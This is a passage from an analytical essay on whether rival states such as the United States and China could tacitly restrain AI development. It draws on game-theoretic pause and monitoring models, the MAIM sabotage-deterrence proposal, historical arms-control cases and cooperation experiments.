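All this assumes total domination, which is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. They also mention writers who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If these writers are right, the country that comes second can still respond, so the threat of later racing still deters somewhat. But it will not deter a government that believes, rightly or wrongly, that whoever builds superintelligence first wins everything.

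### Misreading the rival

Under the rule in the repeated game, a single false alarm would start a race that never stops. False alarms have many possible causes. Downs, Rocke and Siverson studied arms races complicated by deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, and problems of interpretation and control in *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985).

All four have counterparts in AI. A developer could announce a pause and continue its training under another name. An intelligence service might see a busy data centre without learning what the chips compute, or take chips meant to serve customers as preparation for a large training run. And a government might want restraint while one of its companies continues development.

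Downs and Rocke took up the problem two years later in the simulations behind *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*. They compared seven strategies for a state that wants to slow an arms race but doesn't know what kind of opponent it has. For each strategy, they averaged the payoffs against a rival that copies, one that builds up regardless and one that reciprocates cautiously, weighted by each type's likelihood. The best strategy therefore depended on what the state believed about its rival. They ran the comparison in a base case and three variants that each changed one parameter.

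The cautious opponent answers a cut with a smaller one, moving to halfway between the rival's last move and its own. Suppose both states have been adding 6 missiles a year, and one drops to 2 and stays there. The cautious state follows with 4, then 3, then 2.5. But if the first state drops to 2 for only one year and then resumes copying its rival, the two alternate between 4 and 6. A state facing a cautious rival therefore achieves little with a brief cut, and if it sustains the cut, it falls behind for several rounds.

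Setting a deadline for the rival to reciprocate can limit that exposure. Downs and Rocke quote a proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin for the United States to halve its nuclear forces temporarily, partly by piling 20 metres of earth on half of its Minuteman missile silos. If the Soviet Union did the same within six weeks, the cut would become permanent. A pause in AI training would be easier to reverse than Garwin's cut but much harder for a rival to see.

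Downs and Rocke also gave their simulated states a bias in how they perceived each other. They remarked that a larger bias makes tacit bargaining "almost impossible" and that a smaller one would be historically naive. A simpler case shows how bias can do this. Two states copy each other's last increase but perceive it as 10% larger than it was. If they start by adding 4 missiles a year, they will be adding almost 8 after seven rounds, although neither meant to outdo the other.

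Occasional random mistakes can also trap two states in alternating punishment. If both follow strict retaliation and one mistakes a pause for a breach, its response provokes the other to retaliate, and the cycle continues. *Cooperative Strategies in Low Noise Environments* (1996) describes Kollock's claim, based on computer simulations, that generous and forgiving strategies do better than strict retaliation when players can misperceive each other's moves.

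Generosity is riskier in AI if one unanswered breach can decide the race. A country can safely ignore a doubtful sign of a breach, or take time to check it, only if it could still respond later.

### How long a leader could stop

Gan models how much time that is, using a leader and a follower. Capability runs from 0, where AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

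A leader that is six months ahead could halt for about 12 months before the follower caught up, because the follower gains less from diffusion as the gap narrows. In a simplified version, the gap is 6 units when the leader stops, and the follower is moving at 1 unit a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. At that pace it would close the gap in six months. But by the time the gap is down to 3 units, diffusion supplies only 0.4, and near the end the follower has little more than the 0.2 units a month from its own research.

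If the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u) divided by the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the halt. In the simplified version, u is 4 and the monthly share is 0.8/6, or about 13%, which gives 12 months.

The 12 months are an input to the model, though, not a result. Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then calculated that diffusion would have to account for 81% of the follower's initial progress to make the two consistent. Nobody has measured that share directly. A follower that kept pace through its own research alone would catch up in six months.

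The leader does not need its rival's cooperation during those 12 months. When both countries race in the simulation, the probability of a catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months while continuing its safety research, and to 27% if both countries pause for that long. A leader could therefore stop for up to a year purely out of caution, so such a pause would be weak evidence of tacit coordination.

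Mutual restraint is useful because it can last longer. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, but only if the danger ends once the first country reaches the top of the scale. If the other country continues until it also reaches the top, the same pause leaves a risk of 79%.

### Why growing compute ends cooperation

Suppose both countries have paused and the follower secretly restarts. The response window is the time the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later has more compute, so its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two years, even though the capability gap has not changed.

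Whether this leaves enough time depends on what the governments want. Gan assumes that each government values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. Each has half of the control unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond. In a catastrophe, both governments lose the value of survival and of control. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

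| Outcome for one country | Risk of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond (T) | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The rival breaks out and it does not respond (S) | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that discovers a breach gets 1.0 if it races and 0.6 if it waits, so its threat to restart is credible.

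Monitoring intensity, m, is the average number of discoveries per month that monitors would make while a country was cheating. Their chance of making at least one discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheating country gets R if they discover the cheating within the window and T if they don't, so cheating has no advantage once the chance of discovery reaches (T − C)/(T − R). This is the same fraction, about 0.32, as in the repeated game, where it was a weight on the future rather than a probability. Reaching it requires m to be at least 0.383/w, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring.

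Both governments must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. In the example, monitoring at an intensity of m discoveries a month costs each of them 27m, and neither will spend more than 1.5, its gain from mutual restraint over racing (C − R). They will therefore pay for at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. At this intensity, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months long. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the two countries could still deter each other, but the monitoring would cost them more than they gain from cooperating.

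Cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also commit to the same safety research and monitors verify it. This research lowers the risk under a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8%, which makes restraint more valuable and cheating less tempting. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible through month 31.8. The model stops applying there because the planned pause is 36 months long and a later breach could not succeed before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries cannot cooperate even at the start.

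### How far to trust the dates

Gan makes clear that the dates are illustrations, and modest changes in the assumptions alter them substantially. The 18.9 months shrink to 10.9 if compute doubles every three months, or if the leader needs two months to restart. They shrink to 12.4 if growing compute also speeds up the leader's secret advance and 12 months' worth of full-speed progress would be decisive. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up 4.4 months from the start, and at the original cost no amount of monitoring would be both sufficient and affordable. Gan also acknowledges that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence.

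The game's payoffs also assume a 40% risk of catastrophe when both countries race, whereas the simulated race carries an 80% risk. At 80%, the leader would at first rather let a cheating follower go ahead than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes a later race less likely to end in catastrophe, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At 80%, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Fear of catastrophe can therefore make a government unwilling to punish a breach, although it also makes mutual restraint more attractive.

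A successful breach may also be worth less than its payoff in the game. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Cheating is as tempting as the payoffs imply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it against its rival immediately.

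The model's most important assumption for tacit coordination is that both countries agree to monitoring, pay for it and learn the truth from it. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the danger that inspections expose a country's secrets, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see as a reason arms control is rare. Without an agreement, rivals would have to rely mainly on spying, which can raise false alarms, a possibility the model excludes. They would also have no agreed date for the restart and no way to verify each other's safety research.

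Still, the model gives a rough idea of how good the spying would have to be. At the start of the pause, monitoring that took 31 months on average to find a breach would be enough to deter one. After two years, the average would have to be about 15 months or less. Both figures seem achievable for a large intelligence service. But deterrence here means only that the expected gain from cheating is no greater than the expected loss. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breach would still succeed 68% of the time, which would do little to reassure a government that feared permanent defeat.

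### Restraint under threat of sabotage

A threat to resume racing comes too late if the rival is about to win, but a threat to wreck the rival's project does not. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a standoff based on such threats and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

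Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Katzke and Futerman, think that a state would have reason to attack a rival's superintelligence project before it was finished. They add that the rival's loss of control would endanger the state too. A government that foresaw such an attack would not make an open bid for dominance. The threatened state would begin by spying on the developer. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or degrade the training run, as the Stuxnet software sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centres' power supply or cooling. The last steps would be missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

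Hendrycks and colleagues consider defence impractical. Nothing can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders could still reach it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments keep the standoff stable by making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. The paper also recommends that both sides agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972.

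Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss voluntary mutual restraint as implausible. Armed forces want the capabilities that a pause would rule out, and without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone, or in the messaging program Slack, is enough to spy on most AI companies. If so, spies would also quickly discover a secret breach of a pause, and restraint in the repeated game is easiest to sustain when detection is quick. Their argument is stronger if the race has a decisive finish, since early discovery helps little if a state's only response is to start racing from behind.

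In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum have some sympathy for MAIM because it slows both sides, whereas racing speeds them up. But they warn that it risks military escalation and doubt that it could stop progress for good. The danger of escalation would be greatest if developers learned to protect their projects from hacking and other sabotage, because states could then threaten only missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that a larger arsenal of cyberattacks would make missiles unnecessary. They agree that the standoff should not last indefinitely, and expect it to give states a reason to accept verification.

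Another problem with covert sabotage as a deterrent is that its target may mistake it for an ordinary fault. Training runs are unpredictable even without an attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that this gives saboteurs cover. But a developer that blames a software fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve and will try again. A developer might also mistake a real fault for sabotage and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge so that nobody misreads an attack, but a developer could know its rival was ready to attack and still not know whether it had done so.

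Governments would also have to decide when a project had gone too far. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise, so rivals are likely to disagree about the balance of power. A low threshold would invite attacks on ordinary commercial projects, and a high one might let a rival finish its project. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining these thresholds among the open-ended problems that have no purely technical solution.

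It's also uncertain whether states would carry out the threat. Patell and Guest think that some governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining the power to end their sovereignty. But Hatz describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues that AI powers deter attacks on their essential infrastructure by threatening to retaliate. A government that took such a threat seriously would hesitate to sabotage its rival, whose project could then go ahead.

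The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* do not settle the matter. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The United States did neither, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Stuxnet did sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that superintelligence would be a far greater threat than one more nuclear power, though that again assumes the race has a decisive finish.

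"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) needs no treaty, only that governments recognise the situation they are in. It still differs from tacit coordination, because a country that stops for fear of sabotage does not need to expect restraint from its rival. The two should also look different from outside, since a developer that fears sabotage has reason to hide its largest training runs or fortify its data centres, whereas a country that hopes for reciprocity has reason to make its restraint easy to see.

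## Limits that rival powers have kept without a treaty

Rival governments have sometimes limited their weapons without a treaty obliging them to. These cases can show whether the conditions in the models, above all quick detection and a credible response, matter in practice. They are a poor guide to how often such restraint succeeds, because historians are unlikely to record an offer that the other side never noticed.

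### The test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In 1954 an American nuclear test in the Pacific spread fallout over a wide area, and public protests grew in the following years. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, describe the moratorium that followed. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev stopped Soviet tests in March 1958 but kept the right to resume them if the other nuclear powers did not stop theirs. President Dwight Eisenhower stopped American tests in November, on the explicit condition that the Soviet Union did not test either.

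Each side gave up testing new designs. Each could check on the other from a distance, since a large explosion produces fallout and seismic waves that can be detected abroad. Small underground explosions were harder to detect, and talks on a permanent ban broke down amid mutual suspicion and arguments over on-site inspections.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, after sharp disagreements with the United States over Berlin. It cited the tests that France had begun in 1960 as justification. President John F. Kennedy then resumed American tests, citing the Soviet ones among his reasons. American conduct fits tacit coordination well, because the United States announced a conditional limit and dropped it once the condition failed. Soviet conduct is harder to interpret, because neither government had settled whether the limit covered its rival's allies. Moscow was answering a breach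 if it counted France as part of the Western side, but otherwise it broke a limit that the United States was still keeping.

The Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 included the largest explosion ever set off, so preparations must have begun while the testing moratorium still held. Each side could detect the other's tests but not the preparations for them.

Kennedy tried again in June 1963 with a narrower limit, pledging that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as the Soviet Union did not. The Soviet Union paused its tests, and the two governments soon negotiated a treaty that banned all but underground tests. This limit lasted, and each side could check the other's compliance without entering its territory.

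### Reciprocal unilateral measures

Bunn, a former arms control negotiator, and Holloway, a historian, compare nine attempts at reciprocal unilateral measures between 1953 and 1992, including the moratorium. They distinguish three strategies. Suppose a government wants its rival to take nuclear warheads off missiles. Under graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT), it removes 50 of its own, announces that more will follow, and invites the rival to do something similar, without insisting on a reply at first. Under tit-for-tat, it removes 50 and waits to see what the rival does before removing more. Under conditional reciprocity, it offers to remove 100 if the rival removes 100 too.

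Most of the successful measures were conditional. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks came before every successful conditional measure in the years after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Through talks, the initiator learned what reply to expect and got the attention of the other side's slow-moving bureaucracy. During the crisis itself, the American and Soviet governments agreed to remove missiles from Cuba and Turkey under a secret unwritten deal, so their restraint was not tacit.

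Only one of the nine cases came from tit-for-tat, and in that case neither superpower attacked the other's reconnaissance satellites. The Soviet Union had sent the first satellite over other countries in 1957, so it could hardly object when American ones flew over Soviet territory. American officials told Congress and the press that they did not intend to destroy Soviet satellites. This is the closest of the nine to a tacit understanding, and it also protected each side's means of watching the other.

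An offer of restraint can also fail because the rival sees another reason for it. Between 1953 and 1961, Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration called the cuts propaganda and did not reciprocate. It argued that the Soviet economy had forced them and that they had little military importance in a nuclear age. Economic factors probably played a major role. In 1961, after Kennedy asked for more missiles and called up reserves over Berlin, Khrushchev abandoned the cuts he had announced the year before. A Chinese slowdown in AI during a chip shortage would invite the same response in Washington, even if Beijing meant it as an offer.

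### The withdrawals of 1991

The largest exchange came as the Soviet Union was collapsing. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home most of its non-strategic nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and short-range missiles, and take such weapons off its surface ships. It would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads. Bush suggested that the Soviet Union do the same but did not make his own steps conditional on it. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced a similar but broader withdrawal, which was expected to cover at least 10,000 weapons.

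Neither side could verify what the other did with its warheads. By 1998 the two countries were reportedly dismantling 1,500 to 2,000 a year, but they had not agreed on how to account for them.

Gorbachev replied quickly and with similar steps, which suggests that his choice depended partly on Bush's. But both governments also had reasons of their own. Bush wanted to keep Soviet tactical nuclear weapons away from whoever came to power in the outlying republics, and Moscow had already begun to withdraw them from there. Bush also risked little by moving first, because he could have sent the American weapons back if Moscow had not reciprocated. Much of the exchange could therefore have been parallel behaviour rather than coordination.

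No treaty replaced the two announcements. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, did not cover non-strategic weapons. In 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station such weapons in Belarus, a former Soviet republic from which Moscow had removed them. A treaty might not have prevented this. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the two sides had already abandoned treaties on intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

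Sceptics of arms control would say that the superpowers gave up only what they could spare. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think-tank, argues that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. That argument fits the withdrawals of 1991 better than the test moratorium, since both superpowers were still developing new warheads when they stopped testing. The institute adds that Washington is reluctant to respond to violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process, but this applies less to tacit limits, which involve no such process.

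### Gas and germs

In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all had poison gas, and apart from isolated incidents none of them used it on European battlefields. A treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, did ban the use of gas, but it provided for no inspections and let states produce and store as much gas as they liked. Several states had reserved the right to retaliate with gas, and the United States had not ratified the protocol.

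Any large gas attack would have been obvious to its victims at once. "No gas" was also a simpler limit than one on the amount or the target. In 1942 Winston Churchill publicly threatened to use gas against German cities if Germany used it on the Soviet Union, so each side knew that a breach would bring retaliation. Germany may have given up a large advantage by holding back, because it had nerve agents that the Allies lacked. German experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too, and this mistake helped to preserve the limit.

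The restraint on gas lasted until Germany surrendered, but it did not protect victims who could not retaliate in kind. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Germany murdered prisoners with it in extermination camps. This suggests that fear of retaliation mattered more than law or moral scruple. Armies were also cautious because gas could slow their own advance. The powers limited only the use of gas and kept producing it throughout the war. The equivalent for AI would be two countries that build the most capable systems they can but refrain from certain uses of them.

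By contrast, the Soviet Union broke a limit on biological weapons that it had accepted by treaty. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for a Soviet response. In 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned development, production and stockpiling but had no inspection system. The Soviet Union then expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines.

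Outsiders did get hints of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. But the West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Moscow did not admit to it until 1992. The ban on biological weapons was legally binding and as clear as the rule against using gas, but it lacked a way to tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory.

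### A naval race in plain sight

Downs and colleagues compared three ways to slow an arms race: negotiation, tacit bargaining, and unilateral action, in which a state changes its own forces without bargaining over a reply. They examined how well each works under uncertainty and with different sets of preferences. A government in a deadlock, which prefers an arms race to mutual restraint, will refuse any offer, however a rival makes it. A government in a stag hunt prefers mutual restraint and may need only reassurance that its rival will hold back too.

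Unilateral action can backfire even when it is purely defensive. In one example, a state builds defences that make each enemy weapon 10% less effective. To achieve the same effect as before, the rival must buy roughly 10% more weapons and spend roughly 10% more. If the higher cost leads it to settle for 5% less effect, it still ends up with about 4.5% more weapons than before, whereas settling for 15% less leaves it with about 6.5% fewer. Whether the defences slow the race depends on how sensitive the rival is to cost, which the builder may not know.

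Downs and colleagues drew their examples from races that did not end in war. They cite the political scientist Samuel Huntington's list of eight such races, which dates the end of the Anglo-German naval race to 1912, two years before Britain and Germany went to war. Without races that led to war for comparison, such a sample cannot show whether restraint keeps the peace. A race can also end peacefully without any restraint, as the first one on the list did.

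France had traditionally accepted a navy two-thirds the size of Britain's, but after a diplomatic crisis over Syria in 1840 it aimed for parity (*To Arms Control or Not*, 2010). It turned to steam, where Britain's large sailing fleet gave no advantage, and Britain responded by converting its own ships. By 1859 the two had about the same number of steam-powered battleships. According to Sondhaus's *Ironclad Revolution*, France also turned to armour, laying down the frigate Gloire in March 1858 and authorising five more ironclads, which alarmed Britain and made it resolve to respond in kind.

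Britain and France could easily see what ships the other was building. The British politician Richard Cobden remarked that France could no more hide building a warship at Toulon than building a great hotel in Paris. Even so, the two governments never negotiated about their fleets, and British fears of invasion flared up three times between 1847 and 1861. The openness let each side match the other's ships, but it did not show Britain whether France meant to invade.

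According to *To Arms Control or Not*, cost was the main restraint on the naval race between Britain and France. Both countries spent less on defence in 1851 than in 1847, and in 1848 Parliament refused to raise income tax for the militia. The race ended in 1866 with Britain back at its old ratio of three ships to France's two. StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870* dates Britain's recovery earlier, and says it had twice as many ironclads in service as France by 1864. In both accounts, France fell back to second place because a richer country outbuilt it. That was not tacit coordination, and neither would be a limit imposed by a shortage of chips.

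Breemer (2011), in *The Great Race*, attributes the naval competition of this period more to the opportunities that new technology offered than to strategic need. Each new design made part of the existing fleets obsolete and gave the weaker navy another chance to catch up. Similarly, a country that has accepted second place in AI under one training method might try again when a new method appears.

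### Why openness is dangerous

States rarely agree to inspections, even though inspections might have exposed Biopreparat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting its rival look. But an inspector looking for banned weapons also sees other things, such as where a base is vulnerable, so a state that opens itself enough to reassure its rival may make itself easier to attack.

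Their model first asks when a limit can hold without inspections. One state is tempted to arm in secret, and the other watches from outside. The limit can hold if

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. A successful effort always becomes known. S is the two sides' combined savings from the limit, and is therefore the most that the rival can offer as a reward for compliance and later take away. G is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, k is the cost of the effort, and d is the discount factor. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

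Suppose S is 20, G is 100, k is 1 and there is no discounting. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success per period, the rival must be able to detect at least 39% of unsuccessful efforts. If the chance of success is 20%, the figure rises to 94%. A weapon that a state can build quickly is therefore much harder to limit, even if its value stays the same.

If outside observation is not enough, the tempted state can admit inspectors, which raises τ. But their access must not help the rival so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the bargain. No limit is possible when one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow.

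Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited warships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Small breaches of the tonnage limits might go unnoticed, but the British Admiralty considered them unimportant. Factories that made airliners, however, could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have told the two apart, as they had in Germany after 1918. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", its shortage of war supplies.

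In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them at home. The 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union became possible after negotiators settled on narrower inspections that revealed less. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

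Tacit coordination excludes this remedy, so a tacit limit can hold only where spying and observation from a distance are enough to check compliance. If Coe and Vaynman are right, such a limit should be possible for battleships and atmospheric tests, and very difficult for vaccine laboratories. They themselves expect tacit limits on warships to be easier to sustain than tacit limits on cyber weapons of similar importance.

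Their account may put too much weight on monitoring. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that two sides must be open to a deal before its enforcement matters. Britain and France could easily see each other's ships but never tried to limit them. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty from domestic political events, such as a change of leader, can also make arms control possible.

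### AI and the conditions for restraint

The limits that held best were simple, and a rival could see from outside whether they were being kept. A breach brought little gain and left the other side time to respond.

Frontier AI is closer in visibility to aviation between the wars than to battleships, because the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. A secret training run inside a commercial company would have even better cover than Biopreparat did, because AI companies really are civilian businesses. Model releases are public, so two countries could tacitly stop releasing more capable models far more easily than they could stop training them, although each might then suspect the other of keeping better ones to itself.

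A limit on building very large data centres would also resemble the limits on battleships, since data centres, like battleships, are big and slow to build. The obstacle is that the countries would give up the money data centres earn, whereas battleships have no civilian use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this dilemma, in which states want to restrain military competition without losing valuable civilian uses.

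AI has no obvious numerical limit for rivals to observe, and the French tests show that it can be unclear who a limit binds, even when the limit is simple. A strong new model from a third country, or from a company outside the pause, could give either side a reason or an excuse to resume.

How fast a country could break out of an AI pause depends on what it keeps ready. In Gan's model, catching up takes about a year, which would leave some time to respond. But the Soviet preparations of 1961 show that a government can keep to a limit while getting ready to end it. A paused developer could similarly keep its chips, engineers and training data in place, and an observer would see no breach until it restarted.

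The reward for a breach is the most uncertain of the four. If the AI race has no decisive finish, a few months of secret training might matter as little as the Admiralty thought a few extra tons did. If it does have one, the victim of a breach could not retaliate, and the ability to retaliate was what mattered most with gas.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Some critics reject comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons altogether. The objections Hatz collects include AI's many civilian uses, the large role of private companies, disagreement about its risks, and its fast and unpredictable development. These are good reasons not to copy a nuclear institution. An AI moratorium today would need the cooperation of companies with investors and customers, whereas two heads of government could order the moratorium of 1958.

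Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two cases are not closely alike. If a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, it is worth knowing why. Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that help with the more complex safety technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman describe the same difficulty, and it would arise if American and Chinese developers tried to check each other's models.

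Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose study Hatz also covers, concludes that even security of that standard would not stop the key ideas of advanced AI from leaking to rivals. Ord warns that such leaks would leave a leading team little time for safety research. They could also help a pause hold, because a country that secretly broke it would have trouble keeping the results to itself.

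The comparison also suggests that a limit's effect on the weaker side matters. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activity. According to Hatz's summary of their analysis, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could raise the same objection to a pause that froze an American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely before the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. The test moratorium began ten years before the 1968 treaty, so a narrow halt may not have to wait for such an understanding, although the moratorium lasted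 less than three years.

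## Experiments and simulation games

There are few historical cases of restraint, and most had several causes. Experimenters, by contrast, can set the payoffs, change one rule at a time and watch hundreds of people play. Their players are volunteers or language models, not governments, so the results are better evidence about which conditions help restraint than about what the American or Chinese government will do.

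### Cooperation between strangers

In a typical laboratory experiment, two people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money, anonymously by computer. After each round, the game continues with a probability that both players know, and when it ends, each starts again with someone else. The players see only each other's moves, so any cooperation between them is tacit.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants. The table gives its estimates of how many players cooperate in the first round of a repeated game. In each round, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5.

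| Chance of another round | Players' first game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Cooperation is more common when the game is likely to continue, as the theory of repeated games predicts, but the effect is small until players have experience. The United States and China may race to superintelligence only once, so the first-game column probably matches their position best. In that column, nearly four players in ten defect even when another round is very likely. However, governments have experience from other rivalries and can employ people who know the theory.

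Many players defect even where lasting cooperation is an equilibrium. In the seventh game, 49% of players cooperated in the first round when lasting cooperation was an equilibrium, and 14% did when it was not. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that cooperation also depends on how much a player loses by cooperating while the other defects, and they calculate how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile.

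In one experiment with a 75% chance of another round, a player who defected alone earned twice as much as under mutual cooperation, while one who cooperated alone lost eight times as much as mutual cooperation paid. By the researchers' calculation, cooperating was worthwhile only if a player was at least 80% confident that the other would cooperate, and very few players cooperated. In another experiment, with an 87.5% chance of another round, a player who cooperated alone lost only a third of what mutual cooperation paid. The required confidence was about 5%, and most players cooperated. This suggests that two governments would find a pause harder to sustain if a country that paused alone would fall far behind, even if both would gain from pausing together.

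### Mistakes and second chances

Rivals can misread each other, and *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, added this risk to the game. The 384 volunteers, recruited at a Harvard laboratory, earned $22 on average. In most sessions the computer had a one-in-eight chance of reversing each intended move. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed the other player's.

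The accidental defections also let the experimenters see whether a player would punish a defection, which nobody can tell when both players cooperate in every round. Similarly, a change of course by one AI developer would show whether its rival's restraint was conditional.

With the largest reward for cooperation, players responded to errors as follows.

| Chance that the computer reverses a move | Rounds in which players cooperated | Players who kept cooperating after the other's first defection |
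|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% |

In one experiment with a repeated game, many players said they had taken the first defection for an accident. The most common cooperative strategies were to retaliate only after two or three defections. When the reward for cooperating was large enough to make lasting cooperation an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. When it was too small, players cooperated in only 32% of rounds, and constant defection earned the most. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, in 2016.

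Occasional errors need not destroy tacit coordination, although frequent ones weaken it. But a player who knows that the other will retaliate only after two defections in a row can exploit that patience by defecting every second round. No single round could decide these games, so they do not show whether people would stay patient if they could lose everything by leaving one defection unanswered.

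### Volunteers in an AI race

An experiment from July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), is closer to the subject. People recruited online played companies competing to develop a technology, and the analysis covered the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 points more, whatever the rival did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

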